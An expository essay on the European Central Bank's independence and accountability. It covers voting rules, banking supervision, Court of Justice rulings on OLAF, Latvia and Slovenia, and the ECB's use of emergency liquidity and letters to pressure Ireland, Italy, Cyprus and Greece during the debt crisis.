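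In June 2023 the presidents of the ECB and the European Parliament exchanged letters that set down the two institutions' existing practices in writing. The letters made it more awkward for a future ECB president to stay away from the Parliament, but gave the Parliament no power to reject the bank's decisions or penalise it for them.

Questioning may still influence policy. In a survey that Fromage and Ibrido cite, 55% of the committee's members believed that the ECB took their views into account, but the same percentage thought the dialogue had made no difference to how the bank managed the debt crisis. The hearings also have practical weaknesses. The president often repeats what journalists heard at the last press conference, and for years many members asked about the economy in general instead of the bank's decisions.

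The ECB has become more open over time. Since 2015 it has published accounts of its monetary policy meetings, though without naming the speakers. *Bringing Independence and Accountability Together* (Heldt and Müller 2021) interprets such improvements as a strategic choice by the bank to defend its independence. The public learns more as a result, but the bank is not under a principal's control if it decides for itself how much to explain.

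### What one country's vote is worth

A government has little control over the bank through its own central bank governor, who has at most one of the 21 votes on the Governing Council. The six board members and the 15 governors whose turn it is cast these votes, and a decision on interest rates needs 11.

Averaged over the rotation of voting rights, the German governor has 3.8% of the votes, and a governor from one of the 16 smaller economies has 3.3%. Germany has nearly a quarter of the euro area's population, and Malta has less than 0.2%. The eleven voting governors from the smaller economies could outvote the six board members and the four voting governors from the largest economies combined.

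Every member of the Governing Council had a permanent vote until January 2015, when Lithuania adopted the euro and brought the number of governors to 19. The ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014) likens the rotation system introduced then to that of the US Federal Reserve, where regional presidents also take turns voting. But the Federal Reserve's central board has seven of the twelve votes on its monetary policy committee and can prevail without the regional presidents, whereas the ECB's Executive Board has only six of 21 votes.

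Governors without a vote still attend meetings, receive the documents and speak. Baez Seara and Deyanova suggest that speaking may matter as much as voting, because the council usually works by consensus. A persuasive governor from a small country can therefore have more influence than 3.3% implies, but that influence belongs to the governor, not to their government.

Legally, the governors sit on the council "in their personal capacity", as Mersch put it, rather than as representatives of their countries, and Article 130 forbids them to take instructions. A government cannot recall a governor because of how they voted, and a governor it dismisses can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice.

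The ECB's voting rules make sense only if each governor decides for the euro area as a whole. If governors were delegates, the German public would have good reason to object to having almost the same voting power as Malta, and every country would lose its representation in the months when its governor has no vote. The treaties weight votes by each national central bank's stake only when the banks decide as shareholders, and the board members' votes then have no weight.

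### Banking supervision

The ECB must account more fully for its banking supervision than for its monetary policy. It became a bank supervisor in November 2014 under a 2013 EU regulation. Amending that regulation requires a unanimous vote in the Council under Article 127(6) TFEU, but not ratification by national parliaments. The legislators could also attach conditions to supervision that the treaties do not impose on monetary policy.

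A separate Supervisory Board prepares the ECB's supervisory decisions. The European Parliament must approve the board's chair and vice-chair, but it gives only an opinion on the people who set interest rates. National parliaments can invite a member of the board to a discussion and send the bank written questions. The treaties make the Governing Council responsible for all ECB decisions, so the board's proposals still need its approval. The Council may accept or reject them but not modify them, as *United in Diversity?* (2018) explains.

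Mersch justified the stronger duties by citing the risk to taxpayers, who had to rescue many banks during the financial crisis. Supervisors also have less freedom than monetary policymakers because they apply rules written by EU and national legislators, together with binding technical standards from the European Banking Authority, another EU body. The regulation does not protect the national members of the Supervisory Board from arbitrary dismissal or give them a minimum term.

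Formal duties have not always produced effective scrutiny. When the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, examined the ECB's supervision of banks in 2018, the ECB withheld some documents. The two institutions later agreed on access to data about individual banks, and the auditors stressed that they were "not seeking to audit monetary policy". A 2015 study that Fontan and Howarth cite concluded that no member state had significant parliamentary scrutiny of banking supervision, partly because much of the information is commercially sensitive.

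The German Constitutional Court considered the arrangement in its banking union judgment of 30 July 2019, after German complainants argued that the EU had exceeded its powers. It upheld the regulation on a strict reading, under which national authorities keep their own powers over smaller banks. The exception it had made for monetary policy in 1993 did not cover supervision, so the court had to justify the supervisors' independence on other grounds. The judges acknowledged that independence weakened the supervisors' link to voters, but accepted this because the supervisors had to report to parliaments and answer their questions, and because courts could review their decisions.

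### The bank as trustee

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for the ECB's principal. In *Two Logics of Delegation*, the political scientist Majone (2001) distinguished two reasons for delegating a task. A government that delegates to save itself work should choose an agent that shares its aims and keep that agent under control, but one that delegates to overcome the time-inconsistency problem needs an agent it cannot control.

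The ECB can be compared to a trustee, who manages property for beneficiaries but does not take orders from them. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001), Majone argued that the trustee's duty to act for others, the fiduciary principle, should be central to how such bodies are governed. Da Conceicao-Heldt (2016), in *Accountable to Whom and How?*, used the ECB as an example of a trustee and the European Commission as an example of an agent. Agents answer mainly to superiors, supervisors and courts, while trustees depend more on their peers' opinion and their public reputation.

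The trustee model fits the treaties better than the employment model. The governments deliberately left out the power to instruct the bank. Heldt and Müller explain this as a trade-off in which the governments preferred competence to control. The absence of that power therefore cannot by itself prove that something has gone wrong.

But a trust needs terms clear enough to reveal a breach, and somebody who can enforce them. The ECB's objectives are vague. Fontan and Howarth observe that if the governments left them vague to give the bank freedom, the bank can hardly depart from them, because it defines them itself. The beneficiaries can rarely sue, and they want different things. A rate rise that pleases German savers can hurt Italian borrowers, and the treaties contain no rule for weighing their interests against each other.

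The model is also less convincing when the bank does more than keep prices stable. In *The democratic deficit and European Central Bank crisis monetary policies*, Högenauer and Howarth (2019) examined the argument, associated with Majone and the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, that technocratic policymaking can be legitimate without direct democratic control. They concluded that the ECB's policies from 2010 onwards had undermined its democratic legitimacy.

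### The missing principal

Other scholars regard the lack of a principal as a defect. In 1998 Elgie compared the planned ECB with the newly independent central banks of Britain and France. He found that the British and French reforms had preserved indirect political accountability, but that the ECB's design had a distinct "democratic deficit".

Elgie's later article set out the case for each side without choosing between them. The bank's defenders could argue that it was acting as its principal, the governments, had intended, because they had wanted an autonomous institution. Critics could reply that the bank neglected its secondary objective. Christa Randzio-Plath, who chaired the Parliament's economic affairs committee, repeatedly pressed Duisenberg to explain when the bank would act to support employment. Critics could also argue that the governments had changed their minds since Maastricht,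 and Elgie cited the French government's campaign in 2000 to build up the Eurogroup as a political counterweight to the bank.

The French campaign is weaker evidence for the critics than it first appears, because France was only one member of a collective principal. When the member governments disagree, they have no shared current wish for the bank to disobey, only the text they last agreed on. Elgie treated the Council as a single principal for simplicity, which hides this problem. Disagreement among governments leaves the old mandate in force, which makes both the bank's legal position strong and the critics' complaint serious.

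Elgie also thought fire alarms useless for the ECB, because the "fire brigade" could not respond. This proved too pessimistic, since Fontan and Howarth show that private plaintiffs in Germany eventually found a national court willing to act on their complaints. But a court can rule only on whether the bank has stayed within its powers and used them lawfully, so it cannot replace a lawful policy with one that voters would prefer.

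Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, supports independent central banks but doubts that the usual case for them works in the euro area. Tucker (2020) bases the case for independence on the separation of powers between legislature and executive. A government that controlled the currency could pay its bills through inflation instead of asking parliament for taxes, so an independent central bank protects parliament's power over public money. The euro area has no parliament with general power to tax and spend, so the ECB lacks the legislature that this argument requires.

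Tucker sees a good case for giving the ECB an especially tight mandate, but thinks such a mandate conflicts with the bank's actual role as the euro area's emergency economic actor. SAFE's *Sir Paul Tucker calls for more democratic control* (2018) reports a 2018 lecture in which he called the ECB an "accidental political sovereign" and said that the euro area would have fallen apart without it. This criticism is more precise than the general complaint that nobody controls the bank. A trustee with a narrow task can do without a principal, but in an emergency somebody must decide who bears the risks, and the ECB has no superior to pass that decision to.

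### The people of Europe

The ECB claims to serve the public. Otmar Issing suggested in 1999 that the bank's principal could be "collectively the people of the EU11", the eleven countries that then used the euro. After the debt crisis, the bank changed the mission statement on its website from serving "Europe's citizens" to serving "the people of Europe".

*We serve the people of Europe* (Lokdam 2020) interprets the new wording as part of an attempt to give the bank's authority a different basis. During the crisis the bank had used emergency powers that were hard to derive from the rules of 1992. Citizens are individuals with rights under those rules, whereas a people, in political theory, can authorise something new, such as the bank's 2012 offer to buy the bonds of states in a rescue programme. Lokdam also finds that the bank's descriptions of its own work shifted from strict adherence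 to rules towards flexibility and discretion.

The phrase reasonably describes whom the bank should benefit, but it is a weak account of who authorised the bank's actions, because the people in question have no way to give or refuse consent. In national elections, euro-area citizens vote in 21 separate electorates with different views of the bank. Voters in the six EU countries outside the euro also elect the European Parliament, so no parliament represents the euro area alone. The euro area's voters have never decided anything as one people, and nobody can know whether they would have approved the 2012 offer.

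## Can an EU body or a single member state interfere with the ECB?

Article 130 forbids EU institutions and governments to influence the ECB's decision-makers, but it does not define influence. An inspection of the bank's offices, a criminal case against a governor or a large claim for damages could put pressure on a central bank without any mention of interest rates. The Court of Justice has ruled on all three since 2003. It let an EU office investigate fraud at the ECB but limited what Latvia and Slovenia could do to their own central banks.

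### The anti-fraud office

In March 1999 the entire European Commission resigned after independent experts reported favouritism and financial misconduct. The following month the Commission created the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF). A regulation adopted in May let the office investigate inside every institution and body established by the treaties. Its staff could enter premises unannounced, inspect accounts and copy documents.

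The ECB thought the regulation did not apply to it. In October 1999 the Governing Council assigned fraud investigations to the bank's internal audit department, monitored by three independent outsiders. The Commission, supported by the European Parliament, the Council and the Netherlands, asked the Court of Justice to annul this decision. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had also kept such investigations for its own staff and faced a parallel lawsuit, according to the Court of Justice's *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank (ECB)* (2003).

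The dispute was partly about what kind of organisation the ECB was. Goebel (2005), in *Court of Justice Oversight Over the European Central Bank*, traces the bank's position to a theory developed by Chiara Zilioli, its deputy general counsel, and the lawyer Martin Selmayr. They argued that the ECB was "a new Community" alongside the European Community, the core of the EU at the time, rather than part of it. In their view, the member states had given the bank its powers directly rather than through the Community's institutions. The treaty did not include the ECB in its list of institutions, and the bank had its own legal personality, budget and power to make binding rules. Zilioli and Selmayr compared its status to that of the International Monetary Fund, which is linked to the United Nations but not subordinate to it.

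Both authors accepted that the treaties and the Court's rulings bound the ECB. But an organisation outside the Community could plausibly claim that the Community's ordinary legislation, such as the anti-fraud regulation, did not apply to it.

The theory had many critics. The lawyer Ramon Torrent argued that the ECB was simply the Community's central bank. The treaty named monetary union as a means of achieving the Community's aims, and the Community had set up many bodies with their own legal personality. Smits (2003), in *The European Central Bank in the European constitutional order*, added that the ECB did not run the monetary union alone, since the Council had powers over exchange-rate arrangements and the rules on banks' minimum reserves. Smits also pointed to a January 2003 judgment in which a lower EU court struck down the ECB's rules on education allowances because they treated staff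 unequally. The court respected the bank's right to make its own staff rules but held it to the general principles of Community law.

Zilioli was one of the lawyers who represented the ECB before the Court of Justice. *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003* (2003) records the bank's arguments and the judges' answers. The judges held that the ECB "falls squarely within the Community framework", because the treaty had created it and required it to contribute to the Community's objectives. They did not mention the "new Community" theory, which Francis Jacobs, the advocate general who advised them on the case, had expressly rejected.

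The ECB mainly argued that Article 130 (then Article 108) protected all its powers, including those over its staff and internal organisation. It said that even the threat of an investigation might put pressure on members of the Governing Council. The bank conceded that the likelihood of this was "extremely small", but argued that because OLAF was a department of the Commission, nervous financial markets might suspect the Commission of using OLAF to influence monetary policy.

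The Court replied that the article shields the bank from political pressure so that it can carry out its tasks, but does not exempt it "from every rule of Community law". Members of the Commission are also forbidden to take instructions, in nearly the same words, yet they are still subject to legislation. The ECB had not shown how a fraud investigation would interfere with its tasks. OLAF's director could not take instructions from the Commission and needed sufficiently serious suspicions to open a case. The ECB could restrict access to sensitive material if it proved this was necessary. If some investors misunderstood these arrangements, that did not make the regulation unlawful. Jacobs thought the bank's reputation would suffer more if no outsider could clear staff accused of fraud.

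The bank's other arguments failed too:

- **Money.** The treaty allowed laws against fraud affecting the Community's "financial interests". The ECB said this meant the Community budget, from which it received nothing. The Court held that the phrase also covered the ECB's own resources.
- **Consultation.** The legislators had not formally consulted the bank. The Court held that they had to do so only in fields where the ECB had specific tasks and expertise, and fraud prevention was not one of them.
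- **Proportionality.** The ECB considered its existing auditors sufficient. The Court gave the legislators broad discretion and accepted their preference for a single specialised office over separate schemes that each body designed for itself.

The Court annulled the ECB's decision. Goebel describes the independence the Court recognised as functional, meaning that it protects the bank's work on monetary policy and related tasks but does not put the bank beyond the law. Any EU law that affects the bank must therefore be judged by its effect on those tasks, and the ECB has to show the harm. Fraud was an easy case, particularly after the bank's concession about the likelihood of pressure. The judgment gives much less guidance on a law closer to monetary policy, such as one restricting which securities the ECB may buy.

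The ECB accepted the regulation within weeks, as Agence Europe's *European Central Bank accepts it will have to let OLAF carry out* (2003) had reported by 1 August 2003. It was slower to give up its claim to a special status. Tohidipur, in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, observed that the ECB still saw itself as an institution of its own kind even after the proposed European constitution of 2004 had called it a Union institution. That constitution never took effect, but Article 13 TEU has listed the ECB among the EU's institutions since 2009, which removes the best textual argument for the "new Community" theory.

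### The suspended governor

On 19 February 2018 Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, from performing his duties. It was investigating him on suspicion of bribery, which he denied. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both challenged the ban before the Court of Justice under Article 14.2 of the Statute, which lets a state dismiss a governor only on the grounds that apply to Executive Board members, such as serious misconduct.

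Article 14.2 of the Statute is an exception to the usual division of labour between European and national courts. A challenge to a national measure normally goes through a national court and a preliminary reference, and the national court decides what happens to the measure, as Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*. The Commission can also sue a state directly, but the Court then only declares that the state has broken the law, and the state must remedy the breach. In the Latvian case, the Court itself annulled a national authority's decision. The provision had existed since 1993, but nobody had used it before, according to Smits in *ECJ annuls a national measure against an independent central banker*.

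The judges first held that a temporary ban counted as relieving a governor from office, as The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019) reports. This broad reading makes sense because a government could otherwise avoid the rules on dismissal by suspending a governor and renewing the suspension until his term ran out.

Latvia lost because it had not produced evidence of the serious misconduct it alleged, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019). The Court left the question of Rimšēvičs's criminal guilt to the national courts and asked Latvia only for sufficient indications that he had committed serious misconduct. This is a low threshold for a state with a real case, and documents or witness statements connecting the governor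 to a bribe might have met it. Since Latvia supplied no such evidence, the judgment of 26 February 2019 does not show how strong the indications must be.

### Seized documents

Both Slovenian cases grew out of a bank rescue in 2012 and 2013. The Slovenian authorities suspected officials of abusing their positions during the restructuring of a bank. On 6 July 2016 the authorities searched the central bank, Banka Slovenije, and seized paper and electronic documents, including the governor's communications. The ECB, which had not agreed to this, objected that some of the material belonged to its archives, which a protocol to the treaties declares inviolable. The Commission eventually sued Slovenia.

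The central question was whether the ECB could have archives in another institution's building. Slovenia was investigating a national bank rescue, and the documents were in the offices of a national authority, Banka Slovenije. But Banka Slovenije is also part of the Eurosystem, and its governor sits on the ECB's Governing Council, so his files contained material on the euro area's monetary policy. The Court ruled on 17 December 2020 that documents connected with the Eurosystem's tasks are part of the EU's archives even when a national central bank holds them. Zieliński (2025) calls this definition very broad because it includes documents that the national central banks wrote themselves.

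The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore ruled that Slovenia had broken EU law by seizing the documents unilaterally (*By unilaterally seizing documents that are part of the archives*, 2020). The court also found that Slovenia had violated the duty of sincere cooperation, which requires the EU and its members to help each other carry out the treaties, by not working properly with the ECB afterwards to undo the consequences.

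Prosecutors can still ask the ECB to release the documents after the ruling and, if it refuses, seek permission from the Court of Justice. AEA-EAL, an association of European lawyers, notes in its account of the judgment that the bank had said it would not refuse to waive the protection if Slovenia met certain conditions.

### The bill for a bank rescue

During the same rescue, Banka Slovenije had cancelled shares and junior bonds in failing banks, so that investors bore losses before taxpayers did. Slovenia's parliament later passed a law requiring the central bank to compensate some of those investors out of its own funds. Banka Slovenije challenged the law in Slovenia's constitutional court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

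On 13 September 2022, the Court held that a state may make its central bank pay for damage if the bank or the people acting for it seriously breached their duty of care. But the state may not make the bank compensate certain investors merely because they lost their money and had low incomes. Helping such people is a task for the state, so a central bank that pays for it is financing the government, which Article 123 prohibits.

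The Court also examined where the money would come from. Under the Slovenian law, the central bank would first have used profits set aside for the purpose, then up to half of its general reserves, and finally a loan from the state. A bill large enough to impair its work would have made it dependent on the government for funds, contrary to Article 130. Even without instructions from a minister, a central bank that must negotiate with the finance ministry over its debts has a reason to keep the ministry happy.

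Slovenia's constitutional court repealed the entire law the following year, according to Banka Slovenije's *Act on Judicial Relief Granted to Holders of Qualified Bank Credit*. The ruling may also affect other countries. In *The Limits of the Powers of the Central Bank in Slovakia*, Čunderlík (2025) considers Slovakia's rules on central bank liability potentially incompatible with the ban on monetary financing and a threat to the central bank's financial independence.

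### Protection from pressure or from prosecution?

Criminal law matters more for central bankers than for most officials because no one can dismiss them for bad policy. It would be a serious defect if independence also protected them from the police. Costa (2019) discussed the Latvian case against the background of alleged corruption and money laundering in member states, which concern the whole Union. Suspending an official is often most useful early in an investigation, when he could still destroy files or pressure witnesses. At that stage, however, prosecutors have the least evidence and the best reasons to keep it secret.

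Without the Court's protection, however, a government could use a criminal investigation to replace a governor whose views it disliked with a more obliging one. Controlling one small country's vote would rarely change a decision, but the effect on the other governors would be more harmful. If one government could suspend its governor without showing evidence, all governors would have to consider how their own government might react to their votes. The other countries that share the currency would have no remedy.

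The reply is convincing in the Latvian case, because Latvia remained free to investigate and could have kept the suspension in force by producing some evidence. Prosecutors later put Rimšēvičs on trial, and the trial court asked the Court of Justice whether his seat on the ECB's councils gave him immunity. In November 2021 the Court of Justice answered that immunity covers only official acts, which do not include corruption. The case does not show that Latvia was trying to influence monetary policy, but the protection would be of little use if a governor first had to prove a government's motive.

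The ruling on the Slovenian documents is harder to defend. It requires investigators to approach the ECB before they seize Eurosystem documents, even when the suspect sits on the ECB's own Governing Council. This delays the investigation and may warn the suspect. The ECB also has an interest in the outcome, since a scandal involving a governor would damage its reputation. The Court of Justice can grant permission if the ECB refuses without justification, but this does not prevent the delay. The ECB has less need of such broad protection for files on a bank rescue than for files on future interest rates, but both may be on the same governor's computer.

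## Did the ECB override elected governments during the debt crisis?

Article 130 forbids governments to put pressure on the ECB, but nothing in the treaties forbids the reverse. This began to matter in 2010, when investors stopped lending to several euro countries at rates the countries could afford. Banks in those countries came to depend on central bank money, and the ECB could influence how much they received. Many people in the debtor countries complained that the ECB used this power to dictate budgets, labour laws and rescue terms to elected governments.

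### Emergency liquidity assistance

Much of the pressure came through emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), in which a national central bank lends newly created money to a bank that has run short of cash. Ordinary Eurosystem loans require good collateral, meaning assets that the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay, and a bank in trouble may have too little left. The ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024) sets out the current procedure:

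1. The bank turns to its national central bank, which lends against other collateral and charges a penalty interest rate.
2. The national central bank bears any loss, unless a third party such as its government has guaranteed the loan.
3. It reports every loan to the ECB within two business days. If it expects to lend a bank more than €500 million, it informs the Executive Board in advance.
4. Above €2 billion, the Executive Board decides whether the Governing Council needs to consider the case. The national central bank can go ahead unless the council prohibits the loan within 24 hours.
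5. In a longer crisis, the national central bank can ask the council not to object to any lending below a certain ceiling, which may cover several banks at once.

The ECB's Governing Council may object to a national central bank's emergency loans only if they interfere with the tasks and objectives of the European System of Central Banks. Article 14.4 of the Statute requires a two-thirds majority for an objection. If everyone votes, that is 14 of the 21 votes, so eight members can block it. Lending to an insolvent bank violates the ban on monetary financing, because rescuing such a bank is the state's responsibility. The agreement on emergency liquidity assistance treats a bank as solvent if it meets four minimum capital ratios or has a credible prospect of meeting them again within 24 weeks.

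For much of the crisis, outsiders could not check whether the ECB was following its own rules for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). The ECB did not decide to publish them until October 2013 (ECB 2013), after it had used ELA to put pressure on Ireland and Cyprus.

### Ireland, November 2010

The Irish government guaranteed its banks' debts in September 2008, and losses from a property crash then overwhelmed the banks and the state. The ECB's *Irish letters*, a collection of documents with ECB commentary, puts Eurosystem lending to Irish banks at about €140 billion by November 2010. This was around 85% of Ireland's GDP and a quarter of all the ECB's lending.

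On Friday 19 November Trichet (2010), then the ECB's president, wrote to the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan. The Governing Council had authorised more ELA the day before, but would do so again only if the government committed itself in writing to four things:

- asking the other euro countries for a rescue;
- cutting its deficit, reforming the economy and restructuring the banks, in agreement with the Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the ECB;
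- providing the banks with the capital they needed, from the rescue loans and its own cash reserves;
- guaranteeing the repayment of ELA in full.

Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the following week. The legal grounds he cited were the ban on monetary financing, the need for the banks to be solvent and the protection of monetary policy. These grounds support the demands for capital and a guarantee, and arguably the demand for a rescue, since Ireland could no longer raise the capital alone. They give much less support to the demand for general economic reforms.

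Trichet also wrote as though ELA needed the council's authorisation. The ECB said in its *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014), which concerned Cyprus, that it "neither provides nor approves" ELA and can object only by a two-thirds majority. If so, Trichet was in effect warning Lenihan that two thirds of the council would vote to stop the loans. The council's votes are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether that many members would have done so.

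Lenihan replied on 21 November that he fully understood the council's concerns. Ireland applied for a rescue, and a programme followed in December. The ECB (2014) published the letter four years later, after the European Ombudsman had asked it to reconsider keeping the letter secret. On publication, it denied that the letter had pushed Ireland into the programme and blamed the scale of the domestic crisis. Independent sources support this account. The Irish Times' *Tone of Trichet letter made it clear ECB was calling shots* called the letter the clearest threat yet seen, but added that Ireland was already clearly headed for a bailout. The European Parliament (2014) found that the programme was largely based on the Irish government's own recovery plan. The letter probably affected the timing of the request and Ireland's bargaining position more than the need for a rescue.

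A related dispute was over whether investors who held the banks' senior bonds should share the banks' losses. The ECB opposed this. In the case of Anglo Irish Bank in late 2011, it estimated that Ireland could save €3 billion to €4 billion, but thought this too little to justify the risk to other banks in Ireland and abroad. The Irish government paid the bondholders in full. To the extent that this protected banks abroad, Irish taxpayers were paying for the stability of the whole euro area.

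### Italy, August 2011

Italy had no rescue programme, so the ECB's influence there came instead from the Securities Markets Programme. Under this programme, the ECB had been buying Greek, Irish and Portuguese bonds from investors to lower those countries' borrowing costs. In the summer of 2011, Italy's borrowing costs were rising too.

On 5 August 2011 the ECB sent Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, a confidential letter (ECB 2011). Trichet signed it with Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy and soon to succeed him as ECB president. They described these measures as essential: balancing the budget in 2013 instead of 2014, mainly by cutting spending; privatising local services on a large scale; letting individual firms negotiate wages; and reviewing the rules on hiring and dismissal. They also suggested stricter pension rules and, if necessary, pay cuts for public employees.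 Trichet and Draghi wanted the government to act by decree and parliament to ratify the decrees by the end of September.

They cited no treaty article and did not mention bond purchases. Two days later the ECB (2011) welcomed new reform announcements by Italy and Spain and said that "on the basis of the above assessments" it would actively implement its bond-buying programme. The stated legal purpose of the purchases was to help the ECB's interest rate decisions take effect throughout the euro area.

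In his *Interview with Il Sole 24 Ore* (2011), Trichet denied that the bank had traded bond purchases for budget cuts and said there had been no negotiation. This may be literally true, because a government that knew what the bank wanted, and knew that the bank could buy its bonds, had no need to negotiate. Trichet also said that monitoring individual countries' economic policies was a task for the Eurogroup and the Commission, which is hard to reconcile with the bank's letter addressing the retirement age of Italian women.

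The Italian government adopted a €65 billion package by decree on 13 August and brought its target for a balanced budget forward to 2013. Parliament turned the decree into law a month later. In *La lettera della Bce che cambiò l'Italia*, the journalist Marro wrote that the ECB had in effect dictated the decree, but that the government's packages that summer did not meet all the ECB's demands. Italy therefore kept some freedom, and the ECB had announced its bond purchases before the government adopted the decree.

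Keeping the letter secret is harder to defend than the advice in it. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published it on 29 September, after parliament had voted on the package. Until then, Italians could not read what the bank had asked for or judge how much of the package was their government's own policy.

### Cyprus, March 2013

Laiki Bank, the second-largest bank in Cyprus, had lost heavily in Greece. Its ELA debt grew from €3.8 billion in May 2012 to €9.6 billion in early July, according to the Central Bank of Cyprus' *Rescue Programme for Laiki Bank* (2013). The government requested a rescue in June 2012 but had still not agreed on terms when Cyprus held a presidential election in February 2013.

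The Central Bank of Cyprus reports that in January the ECB extended the deadline for Laiki's ELA to 21 March, in order to urge the next government to conclude an agreement soon after the election. The Cypriot central bank was defending its own governor when it published this account, but the account is unusually direct evidence that the ECB timed its ELA decisions to influence a government.

On 16 March the euro countries' finance ministers agreed on a plan that would have taken money from all bank deposits, including those under €100,000, which were supposed to be insured. The Cypriot parliament rejected it on 19 March. Two days later, in its *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2013), the ECB announced that ELA would continue at its current level until 25 March. After that it would consider ELA only if an EU and IMF programme ensured that the banks were solvent.

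Without emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), Laiki would have collapsed. The state would have owed the bank's depositors €6.4 billion in insured deposits, while the deposit insurance fund held only €125 million. On 25 March Cyprus reached a second agreement, which closed Laiki and imposed losses on large deposits but spared insured ones. The parliament's refusal had changed who paid, but Cyprus could not realistically do without a programme.

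The ECB's legal basis for the ultimatum was solvency, and Laiki may well have been insolvent, since it had failed to find private investors to fill a large gap in its capital. But that does not explain why the loans had continued for so long. The ECB later said that it was not Laiki's supervisor and had relied on the Central Bank of Cyprus, which had confirmed that the bank was solvent. If that assessment was right, the ultimatum is hard to justify on grounds of solvency. If it was wrong, the loans should have stopped earlier, and the ECB had tolerated them until a new government was in place to sign an agreement.

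### Greece, June 2015

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that opposed the terms of the country's rescue. Greek government bonds were too risky to serve as collateral for ordinary Eurosystem loans, but the ECB had accepted them on condition that Greece complied with the rescue programme. On 4 February the ECB decided that compliance was no longer credible and stopped accepting the bonds. Greek banks turned to emergency liquidity assistance, which peaked at €87 billion in June, according to *Greece*, a case study from Yale's New Bagehot Project.

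Talks between Greece and its creditors broke down at the end of June, and the Greek government called a referendum on the creditors' terms for 5 July. On Sunday 28 June the ECB announced in *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015) that it would keep the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks at Friday's level. The ECB made no demand of the government, but depositors were withdrawing their money and the banks could no longer borrow more to pay them. The government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

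Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms. The next day, the ECB announced in *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) that it was keeping the ceiling on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) unchanged and adjusting the discounts the Bank of Greece applied to collateral. The government then accepted a new programme, and parliament passed the first measures. On 16 July the ECB let ELA rise by €900 million.

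Draghi (2015) defended the freeze in a letter to two members of the European Parliament. To receive ELA, banks had to be solvent and have adequate collateral, and the value of the Greek banks' collateral depended on whether the Greek state could pay its debts. In *Introductory statement to the press conference* (2015), he added that some people had wanted to cut ELA to zero, which would have destroyed the banking system immediately. The Eurosystem's exposure to Greece was about €130 billion, more than all private deposits in the country. Draghi also pointed out that the Greek government was responsible for imposing capital controls. This was formally correct, but with ELA capped and the bank run continuing, the government had few alternatives.

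The ECB's own supervisors had said the Greek banks were solvent. Draghi replied that they had measured the banks' capital at that moment, whereas the council also had to consider their prospects. Claims on the Greek state probably made up more than half of the largest banks' equity, so a default could have wiped out much of it. Under the 2024 agreement, a bank that meets the capital ratios counts as solvent whatever its prospects, so this argument would be harder to make today.

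In *Draghi Makes His Case*, the economist Mason objected that a test of solvency and collateral has to be applied bank by bank and cannot justify a single limit for a whole country. A limit also encourages depositors to withdraw their money before the banks run out of cash. Draghi's best answer was that the banks all relied on the same weak collateral, but this made the rule circular. The collateral was worth more if Greece reached an agreement with its creditors, so any breakdown in the talks automatically made it harder for the banks to obtain cash. The ECB could therefore strengthen the creditors' position even while following its own rules.

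### The ECB in the troika

The ECB also took part in negotiating the loan terms. In March 2010 the euro countries' leaders agreed to lend to Greece. The Commission, the ECB and the IMF became known as the troika, and later worked in Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus as well. The Commission negotiated the terms on behalf of the finance ministers, in liaison with the ECB and, where possible, together with the IMF. The three institutions then checked whether the government was complying. The finance ministers made the final decisions in the Eurogroup, and the ECB was formally an adviser.

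On 13 March 2014, the European Parliament voted 448 to 140 to adopt a resolution criticising the troika. Its *Enquiry report on the role and operations of the Troika* summarises Parliament's concern that the ECB had a potential conflict of interest, because it was advising on the rescue of countries that owed it money. The IMF had proposed an early reduction of Greece's debts, for example, but the ECB resisted the idea in 2010 and 2011 and refused to take part when other creditors accepted losses in 2012. The ECB cited the danger of contagion, a concern many governments shared, but it also owned Greek bonds.

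The Parliament wanted the ECB to attend future negotiations as a silent observer that could still raise serious concerns. It also complained that EU institutions had become scapegoats for programmes that were the finance ministers' political responsibility. This complaint supports the ECB on an important point, because much of what voters in debtor countries resented came from the elected governments of other countries, which set conditions for lending their taxpayers' money.

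Cypriot depositors who had lost money, including the company Ledra Advertising, tried to hold the Commission and the ECB legally responsible. The Court of Justice ruled on their case and a parallel one on 20 September 2016. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice confirms the dismissal of the actions for annulment* (2016), the judges refused to annul the Eurogroup's statement on the rescue because it was not a decision of the Commission or the ECB. The two institutions had only carried out tasks for the European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' rescue fund, which is outside the EU's legal framework.

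The Court of Justice ruled that depositors could claim damages from the European Commission and the ECB, because both remain bound by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights even when they act outside the EU's legal framework. A lower court had ruled that it could not hear such claims. The Ledra plaintiffs still lost, because the measures served the stability of the euro area's banks and the depositors would have risked losses anyway if the two Cypriot banks had failed. Their claims concerned the terms of the rescue, so the judges did not decide whether the ECB's ultimatum of 21 March had been lawful.

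### Legitimacy and coercion

Högenauer and Howarth base their criticism of the ECB's crisis policies on three conditions taken from defenders of the original arrangement: a clear mandate, no highly visible redistribution and little public controversy. They argue that emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) gave the ECB the power to interfere directly in national economic policy, and so to affect who gained and lost within a country. To show how controversial the bank had become, they note that members of the European Parliament sent it 195 written questions between the 2014 election and the end of 2015, compared with 149 in the previous five years.

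Much of their article concerns bond purchases and low interest rates, which were controversial, but controversy alone does not make a decision illegitimate. The argument about redistribution is stronger, because deciding whether Irish taxpayers or bondholders should bear a loss is normally a job for politicians, and the treaties gave the ECB no guidance on it.

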